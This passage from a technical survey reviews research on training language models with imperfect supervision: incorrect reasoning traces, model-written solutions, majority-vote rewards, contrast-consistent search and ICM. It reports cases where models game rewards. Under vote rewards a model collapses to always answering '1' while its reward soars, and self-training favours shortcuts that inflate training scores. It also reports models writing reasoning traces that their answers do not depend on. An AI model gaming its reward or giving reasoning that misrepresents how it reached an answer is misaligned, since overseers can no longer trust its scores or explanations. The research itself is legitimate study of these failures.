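| No loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 0.2 |
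| Cave-like, correct traces | 40.8 | 56.2 |
| Cave-like, swapped traces | 45.8 | 89.1 |

The networks trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for a maze they solved, yet they usually solved more mazes than the networks trained on correct ones. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths brought the two networks trained on mazes without loops to 89.6% and 99.5%.

The correct paths are still gold labels, so the networks did not learn to solve mazes from the traces alone. The result shows that a trace can help a network without describing how to solve the given problem. The extra tokens may help by giving the network more computation before it has to produce the path, but the experiment does not test this.

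Wrong traces have a less consistent effect when pretrained models answer questions about a text. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used traces that first name the type of question and then quote the relevant facts. Its incorrect traces had the wrong type and the wrong facts, but the right answer always followed. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% when trained with incorrect traces, 52.9% with correct traces and 60.3% with answers alone.

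The advantage of incorrect traces disappeared with the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 79.3% with incorrect traces and 82.0% with correct ones. Both of the small models tested also did better with correct traces on a set of real search queries. On simple reasoning puzzles, both did best with no traces at all. Incorrect traces are therefore sometimes harmless and occasionally useful, but these results give no reason to prefer them.

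### Closeness to the model's own writing

The usual explanation for the advantage of model-written solutions is that they resemble what the student would write anyway. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this resemblance can matter more than having a stronger model write the solutions. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems with solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, on them. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model, kept up to four that reached the same answer as the stronger models, and fine-tuned the original DeepSeek-Math on these instead of the stronger models' solutions.

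Training on the small model's own solutions worked as well as training on about twice as many problems with solutions from the stronger models. The original model also gave its own solutions a higher probability, as the closeness explanation predicts. Doubling the number of problems reduces errors only modestly, though. On GSM8K, the error rate fell roughly as *D*^−0.15, where *D* is the number of training problems, so doubling *D* removes about 10% of the errors. On MATH, the exponent was −0.05, so doubling *D* removes about 3%. Some of the advantage of the small model's own solutions may come from using up to four solutions per problem instead of one.

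Chandra and colleagues tested this more directly by using the 27-billion-parameter Gemma to reword the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. Training on the reworded solutions raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Training on the larger model's own correct solutions brought Gemma-2-9B to 34%. All three models tested on Python programs also improved with reworded solutions.

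These results show that the wording of a correct solution matters, but they don't establish that closeness is the reason. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87 after the rewording, and that drop may be too small to explain a gain of seven points. The rewording may also have made the solutions clearer or more uniform.

Closeness to the model's own writing is not enough by itself. Chandra and colleagues also prompted the large model to write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's loss on each kind of solution at the start of training and its accuracy on MATH afterwards. A lower loss means the text is closer to the model's own writing.

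| Training solutions | Starting loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 0.86 | 17 |
| Model, right answers | 0.57 | 23 |
| Model, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19 |
| Model, flawed throughout | 0.59 | 8 |

The three kinds of model-written solution were almost equally similar to the student's own writing, but the student's accuracy ranged from 8% to 23% depending on which kind it was trained on. When only a quarter of the solutions were flawed throughout and the rest had right answers, the student scored 18%, about the same as with human solutions. Ordinary wrong solutions probably help because much of their reasoning is sound. The researchers read ten of them and found only minor problems in six.

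The closeness of a trace to the network's own way of writing also cannot explain the maze results, because those networks started from random parameters and did not yet have one.

### Attempts to make human solutions teach as well

Human solutions might also fall short because they leave out the steps that led to the answer. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on solutions to 50 problems and tested it on 256 competition problems. It scored 19.3% when trained on correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length.

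Volunteers who had once competed in mathematics contests solved the same 50 problems and wrote down their thinking in much more detail than a textbook would. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.5% after training on these solutions, about the same as with solved examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The volunteers then revised their solutions three times. They first divided them into labelled stages, including "But wait..." where an approach failed, then added simpler special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them. The model's accuracy after these revisions was 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively.

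Phrases that announce a change of mind also do not seem to explain why the model-written solutions work. Removing the ten most common ones from QwQ's solutions lowered accuracy only from 19.3% to 18.7%. Training on fifty QwQ solutions with wrong answers gave 21.2%, so whether the final answer was correct made no clear difference.

Written-out reasoning does seem to matter when models write the solutions, although the human revisions show that imitating its visible form is not enough. Yuan and colleagues compared the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that wrote long chains of reasoning with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not been trained to do so. The larger teacher was more accurate on its own, but the student scored 71.2% on MATH when trained on the smaller teacher's solutions and 67.2% when trained on the larger one's.

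Several people wrote the human solutions, and Du and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent style made the solutions less effective for training. When a language model edited the final version, accuracy rose to 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the instructions. The editing made the solutions more uniform, but it also shortened them and brought them closer to a model's own wording. Training on 50 solutions by one person would help separate these effects.

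The maze results offer some support for the consistency explanation. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped varying shares of the relevant traces for irrelevant ones. Accuracy first fell as the share of irrelevant traces grew, then recovered, and it was at least as high with all traces swapped as with none.

Having several solutions per problem explains less of the advantage of model-written solutions. ReST-EM improved with more than one solution per problem, but model-written solutions beat human ones even with only one. Du and colleagues got 21.2% accuracy from training on five QwQ solutions to each of ten problems, and 19.3% from one solution to each of 50. That difference is probably within the noise for training sets this small.

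Taken together, the results suggest that models learn more easily from solutions with familiar wording and a consistent form, and that what they learn is more useful when the intermediate steps are sound. The human solutions in these experiments had sound steps but lacked the other two qualities. The QwQ comparison is harder to interpret because QwQ is a specialised reasoning model, and its solutions may demonstrate problem-solving habits that the volunteers' solutions don't.

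### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Checking a solution against an answer key doesn't show whether the steps before a correct answer make sense. One of the problems that Chandra and colleagues examined asks how many four-course programmes a student can choose from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if the programme must include English and at least one mathematics course. The answer is 9, with three programmes that include both mathematics courses, three with only Algebra and three with only Geometry.

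Gemma's solution correctly counted the three programmes with both algebra and geometry. It then counted the same three programmes twice more, as "English, Algebra, and another math course" and "English, Geometry, and another math course". The total was 9, which is the right answer, so the solution passed the check. The researchers read ten Gemma solutions with right answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed. Ten is a small sample, but it suggests that filtering by answer can leave a lot of bad reasoning in the training data.

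Some ways of collecting solutions make this worse. When a model fails a problem, an earlier method called STaR shows it the correct answer and asks for a solution that reaches that answer. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the model produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

Self-training can amplify such errors, because it keeps any solution that reaches the right answer. Suppose a model uses a sound method half the time and a faulty shortcut the other half. On the training problems, the sound method gives the right answer 60% of the time and the shortcut, which happens to suit those problems, 90%. After filtering, the shortcut makes up 0.45 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 60% of the accepted solutions. If the model then uses the methods in those proportions and the success rates stay the same, the shortcut's share rises to 69% after a second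 round and 77% after a third.

Accuracy on the training problems rises from 75% to 83% over the three rounds. If the shortcut works only 20% of the time on new problems, accuracy on them falls from 40% to 29%. Someone who watched only the training score would think the model was improving.

Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept the problems fixed and increased the number of the model's own correct solutions from 10,000 to 128,000. Performance levelled off on MATH and eventually got worse on GSM8K. They attribute this to irrelevant or incorrect steps that the answer check does not detect.

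Their remedy also uses the wrong solutions. For each one, they sample many continuations from different points to find the first step after which the model usually fails to recover. They then train the model to prefer a correct solution over the steps up to and including that mistake. The method still relies on final answers, but it combines many of them to estimate which step caused the failure. It worked about as well as having eight times as much correct data, whereas comparing whole right and wrong solutions without locating the mistake brought little improvement as the data grew.

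### Traces that the answer does not depend on

A model trained on correct traces can also write a wrong trace and then give the right answer. On the reasoning puzzles Bhambri and colleagues studied, such a model answered about 94% of the questions correctly, but only about 23% of its outputs had both a right answer and a right trace. The traces would often mislead someone who read them to find out why the model gave an answer.

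Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers does not reliably fix this. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested a model's reasoning traces on 40 tasks in two ways. To see whether the answer depends on the trace, they cut the trace short at every point and compared the model's probability for its final answer with the probability after the full trace. If the probability hardly changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote its reasoning. To see whether someone else could check the trace, they removed the answer from it and had a second model solve the problem from the trace, with and without the original question. A clear trace should lead to the same answer both times.

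After training, the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model depended less on its reasoning traces in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the traces were harder to check in 17. In tasks where the trained model's answers depended little on the traces and the traces were hard to check, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first. Yu and colleagues improved both properties by fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning, or by adding rewards for the two properties. The added rewards did not reduce accuracy.

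### Equal scores that come apart later

A test score at the end of training can also fail to show differences in how well a skill lasts. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to each copy. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. The third trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time.

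All three then solved about 95% of the test problems, as did the original model when prompted to reason. Sheikh continued training the adapters on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The copy that had repeated its solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two did not lose accuracy. Sheikh also ran a harsher test, training the adapters briefly at a higher learning rate on puzzles with bare answers. The same copy fell to 22.5%, while the others stayed above 94%.

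Having several solutions per problem can therefore matter even when it doesn't change the first test score. The third copy had as few problems as the first, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. The effect went in the same direction in repeat runs, but its size varied almost fivefold, and nothing Sheikh measured before the later training predicted it.

Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost ability, so it was still present in the model. Merging the adapter into the model and training a new one also prevented the loss in ordinary instruction training, but not in the harsher tests.

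## Majority vote in place of the answer key

Most of the experiments with model-written solutions used the answer key to choose which solutions to train on. Majority-vote training doesn't use the key. A model answers the same question many times, a program treats the most common final answer as correct, and training rewards the attempts that reached it. On mathematics problems, this often works almost as well as training with the real answers, even when many of the votes are wrong. But if training continues long enough, the model may learn to give the same answer to every question.

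### The vote as a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model's attempt at a question more likely if it earns more reward than the average attempt at that question. If every attempt earns the same reward, the question has no effect on training.

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times and answers 12 five times, 15 twice, and three other numbers once each. The vote goes to 12, so those five attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If 12 is right, an answer key would have given the same rewards. If 15 is right, the vote rewards five wrong attempts and discourages the two right ones.

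Researchers had already used such votes to pick a final answer and to label data for a single round of fine-tuning. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the vote inside a reinforcement-learning loop, which repeats it as the model changes. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. The model attempts each question 64 times for the vote, and 32 of those attempts are used for training. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt, in percent, before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics contests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

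| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains are large in mathematics but small or absent on GPQA. This may be partly because GPQA is a multiple-choice test with only three wrong options per question, so wrong attempts can easily give the same answer and outvote the right one.

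Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the real answers, and its accuracy rose along almost the same curve as with majority-vote labels. The comparison is strict because the two runs differed only in their labels. But both models were tested on the questions they trained on, so the similar curves don't show how they would compare on new ones. Models trained on one of these tests also got better at the others, which is some evidence of wider improvement.

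Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, and its answers averaged 2,339 tokens, not far from the limit of 3,072. Afterwards it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. Its accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. Since the model learned to solve most of the easy problems without an answer key, it could probably solve many of them already, and training mainly helped it finish its answers in fewer tokens.

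### Better than its own vote

After training, the models' single attempts were more accurate than the original models' majority answers. On the AMC problems, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy per attempt was over 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right 66.4% of the time before training, and a single attempt was right 83.4% of the time afterwards.

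This is puzzling if we consider each question separately. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, the wrong answer's share rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%, while the right answer's share falls to 21%, 14% and then 8%. In the end, the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, so its accuracy equals that of the majority vote before training.

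*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this process sharpening. According to its theory, rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence all converge towards sharpening. To become more accurate than its initial majority vote, the model must change its majority answer from wrong to right on some questions, but the rewards for those questions reinforce the wrong answer.

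When the majority vote is wrong, any wrong attempt that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On the AIME problems, only 37% of the first majority votes were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The 7-billion-parameter model's wrong attempts were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of all attempts.

However, the 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The model solved these problems only about 13% of the time, so a program that gave every attempt a 0 would be right about 87% of the time and would teach the model nothing. And when the vote is wrong, every rewarded attempt is wrong too. Scattered mistakes may limit the harm from wrong votes, but they don't explain how a majority answer becomes right.

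### Why wrong votes can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers an explanation. It argues that questions should not be considered separately, because they all change the same parameters. In each training step, the program calculates a change to the parameters for every question in a batch, adds these changes together and applies the total. A question's own contribution therefore has little influence on how the model answers it. In the two models tested, with batches of 128 questions, that contribution accounted for only about 0.1% of the change in how the model answered the question.

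A wrong vote is therefore mostly harmless to its own question if the rest of the batch moves the model towards the right answer. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the main model in the study, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The researchers estimate that updating on the batch still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. The other questions moved the model towards the right answer almost exactly as much with votes as with gold labels.

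To measure what the wrong votes do to the total, Wilson and colleagues split the update into two parts:

update from votes = (1 − *β*) × update from gold labels + remainder

The shrinkage, *β*, is the fraction of the gold update missing from the majority-vote update. The remainder is at right angles to the gold update, and the misdirection, *R*, is the remainder's length divided by the gold update's length. Shrinkage only shortens the step, much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes its direction. With *β* = 0.02 and *R* = 0.24, for example, the model moves 98% as far in the gold direction as it would with gold labels, but the update points 14 degrees away from that direction.

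Misdirection depends on how the errors add up. A hundred pushes of length 1 in unrelated directions give a total of length about 10, because most of them cancel. If they all point the same way, the total is 100. Error coherence measures where a set of errors lies between these extremes. For each wrongly labelled question, take the difference between the push from the vote and the push from the gold label, and keep the part at right angles to the gold update. The coherence, *ρ*, is the average alignment between these errors on different questions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula for misdirection is

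*R*² = *ε* × *q*² × (1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*γ*)

where *B* is the number of questions in the batch, *ε* is the share with a wrong vote, *q* is the typical size of an error relative to a gold push, and *γ* is the coherence of the gold pushes. Let *q* be 1 and *γ* be 0.02, which is close to what the researchers measured for questions with a correct majority answer. The table shows the misdirection in three cases.

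| Wrong votes | Error coherence | Batch of 256 | Batch of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A larger batch removes most of the misdirection when the errors are unrelated, even if half the votes are wrong. But if the errors share a direction, misdirection stays at or above about *εq*√(*ρ*/*γ*), or 0.5 in this example, however large the batch is. The distinction between random and systematic errors in single labels also applies to training directions.

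### Measuring the direction of an update

Wilson and colleagues tested this by storing a compressed version of the gradient from every attempt. They could then calculate the update that any set of rewards would have produced from the same attempts, so only the rewards differ in their comparisons.

Even two updates from gold labels differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and compared updates across them. Their measure was the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two gold updates had a cosine of 0.842, and a vote update and a gold update had a cosine of 0.834. To remove the noise that comes from the choice of questions, they computed

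corrected cosine = *X* / √(*YZ*)

where *X* compares votes with gold labels, *Y* compares gold labels with gold labels, and *Z* compares votes with votes. Here *Z* was 0.831, which gives 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) = 0.997. On all five models they tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, the corrected cosine was 1 within the margin of error. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from wrong votes were no more aligned than the pushes from random rewards, while the gold pushes clearly shared a direction.

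These comparisons leave out questions on which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, because a gold reward produces no push there. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. When every attempt is wrong, a vote can still produce a push, which always favours a wrong answer. Including the excluded questions raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine was still 0.985, which suggests that these errors also cancel in large enough batches. But at a realistic batch size, the vote update differs more from the gold update than the main figures suggest.

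### Random flips and flips by a rule

The most telling experiment changes the pattern of wrong rewards but not their number. Wilson and colleagues started from gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's attempts and made two corrupted sets. In one, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they gave a 0 to the longest correct attempts and a 1 to the shortest wrong ones, so the errors on every question favoured short answers. The table gives the corrected cosine with the gold update.

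| Wrong rewards | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

(A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the values slightly above 1 are measurement noise.) With about 20% of the rewards wrong, random flips didn't change the update's direction, but flips by length turned it 73 degrees away from the gold direction. With 31% wrong, flips by length turned it slightly more than 90 degrees away, so the update pointed partly against the gold direction.

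Random flips shorten the average update. If each reward flips with probability *ε*, a correct attempt gets an average reward of 1 − *ε* and a wrong one gets *ε*, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2*ε*. At *ε* = 0.2, the average update is 60% of its full length but points the same way. The same factor of 1 − 2*ε* appeared in the earlier threshold example.

The rule about length is deliberately harsh. More natural rewards that favour one kind of answer did much less damage. The cosine was 0.982 for a reward model and 0.961 for rewarding agreement with a randomly chosen attempt. The majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the attempts and had a cosine of 0.997.

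The random flips also differ from real voting errors, because a wrong vote affects several attempts at the same question together. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to real voting errors by replacing the gold answer to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models got worse once the share reached 50%, as did Qwen on problems about graphs (networks of points and links), which are rare in pretraining text. How many of these errors a model tolerates thus depends on what it already knows.

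### Where gold rewards stay ahead

Votes and gold rewards pointed the same way at each step but led to different results. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with gold rewards and one with votes. After 20 steps, they tested both on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems. The majority answer over 64 attempts was right on 74.7% of the problems before training, 77.2% after training with votes and 84.5% after training with gold rewards.

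The two copies were much closer on single attempts, where accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with gold rewards. Voting therefore produced about nine tenths of the gold-reward improvement in single attempts, but only about a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer. Voting mostly made the model more likely to give an answer it already tended to favour.

Some majority answers did improve. Among the hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of these (19.7%) had a right one afterwards. Drawing a new set of attempts from the same model corrected only about 7%. Of the 68 majority answers that were right before training, three became wrong. The model never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on others, as the batch explanation predicts.

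Larger batches don't seem to close the gap to gold rewards. With the batch doubled to 512 questions, the vote-trained model still scored lower than the gold-trained model on the hardest problems after ten steps (54.5% versus 58.2%), though the difference was within the margin of error. According to the formula, misdirection from unrelated errors should already be small at 256 questions, so something else must be causing the gap.

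These training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model from the Qwen family, whose models sometimes improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. After about 15 steps, the vote-trained model's outputs became sharply more random, and the researchers did not analyse this change. The measurements on five models cover single updates, not whole training runs.

### Collapse to a single answer

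Training with majority votes can go wrong when it runs longer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, using 16 problems per step and 32 attempts per problem. They tested it on contest problems outside the training set. With two of the three collections of training problems, the model's best scores matched those from training with gold answers.

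On the third collection, 17,398 harder contest problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with gold answers, and then fell steeply. At 16 problems per step, the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with random text followed by the answer 1.

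Always giving the same answer maximizes this reward. If 60% of a model's attempts at a typical question agree with the majority vote, it earns 0.6 on average. A model that always answers 1 agrees with itself every time, so it earns the maximum reward of 1 on every question, but its pseudo-labels are right only when the true answer is 1. Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward jump as accuracy on the test problems collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well. They included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

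Votes don't always get worse at the start of training. In Wilson and colleagues' run, the current model's votes were right on 35% of the problems after 20 steps, while the original model's votes were right on 33% of the same problems. Confirmation bias in image classifiers is a milder form of the same problem, though a few gold labels stayed in the training set there. When the reward depends on votes alone, a wrong answer gets the same reward as an equally popular right one.

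Other researchers have found similar collapses. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. When Rahman and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 questions each, majority voting helped only those with extra pretraining in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, but after 500 steps its accuracy collapsed as it converged on a single output. Every reward of this type that He and colleagues tried, including rewards for confidence, produced the same rise and fall. They found that its timing depends more on how well the original model's confidence matches its accuracy than on the details of the training method. They suggest using the number of steps before collapse to predict quickly how much a model would gain from training with gold answers.

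### How well the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with gold answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same point, so this kept nearly all of the improvement. However, early stopping can't match longer training with gold answers, and it still requires a small answer key.

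They also tried collecting all the votes from the original model before training and never updating them. A model that answers 1 to everything is then rewarded only where the stored vote is 1, so giving the same answer every time no longer guarantees a reward. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated votes. But the model can still learn every mistake in the stored votes, and those votes may become less useful as the model changes. After 20 steps of Wilson and colleagues' run, the original model's votes produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current votes, although the two sets were almost equally accurate.

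Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model three times over on the third of DAPO that was easiest for the original model, and it did not collapse. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained with gold answers on all of DAPO. They could choose the easier problems without an answer key by keeping those on which the model's attempts agreed most. But the reward on these problems quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little to gain from either learning or cheating. They warn that more training could still lead to collapse.

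Small training sets seem safer for a related reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave one fixed answer to each problem. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so training nearly stopped before the model found a single answer that would work for all 30. They also found that small training sets prevent collapse even when all the first votes are wrong. This probably helps explain why TTRL was stable on small tests, and it makes those results a poor guide to training on large collections.

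Later methods change how the votes count. A vote of 34 to 30 produces the same pseudo-label as a vote of 60 to 4, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this discards useful information. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for ignoring how much a vote's reliability varies between questions when the number of attempts is limited. *RESTRAIN* gives less credit to overconfident attempts and to questions with little agreement. Wilson and colleagues calculate that it achieved 97% of the gain from gold labels with one model and 81% with another, though the 97% falls to about 80% on the mathematics tests alone.

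*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. This should help with narrow votes, but a strict threshold can't catch a model that has already collapsed, because its answers all agree. Outside evidence can reveal the collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with tools, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. This works where a tool can check the answer, but it means the signal no longer comes only from the model.

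Rahman and colleagues instead prepared the model before reinforcement learning began. Majority voting did not improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the base version of the same model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, after which majority voting did improve it. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone, without the reasoning, was not enough. The worked reasoning came only from solutions with correct final answers, so the method still uses gold labels, but at an earlier stage of training.

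### From cancelling errors to collapse

The account of cancelling errors explains part of this. Errors do little harm while they are unrelated, but once the answer 1 starts to win votes on many different questions, the wrong votes all push the model towards always answering 1, much as the flips by length all pushed it towards short answers. The account predicts that training will go wrong when this happens, but not how or when the errors come to push the model the same way.

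Wilson and colleagues' own measurements show early signs that the errors share a direction. Errors at nine successive steps had an average cosine of 0.030 with one another, well below the 0.400 for gold updates but above the 0.001 for random rewards. Their sum also grew slightly faster than the square root of the number of steps, which is roughly the rate expected if the errors were unrelated. Over the whole run, the gap between the reward and the model's actual accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15 with votes but hardly changed with gold rewards.

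The run may have ended too early to show a collapse. At 256 problems per step, its 26 steps covered about 6,700 problems, and Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after between 6,400 and 9,600. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and problems, but it means that agreement with gold updates was measured in the part of training where votes were already known to work.

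Batch size may matter too. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 questions per step, but the gold pushes need about 40 to 65 before their shared direction outweighs what is specific to each question. In the earlier example with 25% wrong votes and unrelated errors, a batch of 16 would raise the misdirection from 0.20 to 0.44. Later steps can cancel these errors only if they remain unrelated as the model changes.

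The direction of the first updates also does not predict which models will fail. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a corrected cosine of 0.997 before training, as good as the Qwen models, yet it did not improve when Rahman and colleagues trained it with votes. Other kinds of weak supervision did not help it much either, so the cause may be what this model can learn from reinforcement learning, more than the votes themselves.

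A fuller explanation probably has to combine the cancelling errors with what the reward reinforces in the long run. At first, the changes that raise agreement on many questions at once are mostly good ones, such as finishing the answer and using a sound method. Once the model has made most of these changes, giving a uniform answer may become the easiest way to raise agreement further. This would fit the earlier collapse on harder problems, where real improvement is more difficult. It would also explain why votes from the original model prevent collapse despite being a weaker signal, since the model can't change them by changing its own answers. Tracking error coherence throughout a run that collapses would test this explanation, which predicts that coherence should rise before accuracy falls.

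## Internal Coherence Maximization: a model fine-tuned on labels it finds for itself

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) compares a model's answers to different questions, whereas majority-vote training compares its answers to the same question. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, then fine-tunes the model on that set. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that this almost matched training on gold labels in two tests. Researchers have since come close to the same scores with much simpler methods, but training on gold labels did much better than those methods when there was more training data.

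### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method looked for consistent answers in a model's internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe reads the activations for each statement and outputs the probability that the statement is true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

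loss = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Without it, a probe that always output 0.5 would have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. To stop the probe from just detecting the last word, the researchers first subtract the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

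CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five language models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's did not fall. CCS did get a little help from gold labels, because its loss can't determine which end of the scale means "yes" and the researchers used whichever reading scored better against them.

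*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy this loss. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Minimizing the loss therefore gives no reason to expect the probe to learn truth, and what it learns depends on which feature stands out most in the activations.

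To test this, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead. In a subtler version, they told the model that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics.

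Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods based on consistency to have the same problem. A language model has to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they write, and those beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth.

### The score

ICM adds a stricter requirement. It starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The prompt contains examples with their labels, and the model predicts the label of one more example. The score for a whole set of labels is

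score = *α* × Σᵢ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

where *xᵢ* is an example and *yᵢ* its label. The sum measures mutual predictability. An arbitrary set of labels does badly on it, because knowing the other labels doesn't help the model predict any one of them.

The second part counts violations of simple logical rules. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and reply A can't be both better and worse than reply B.

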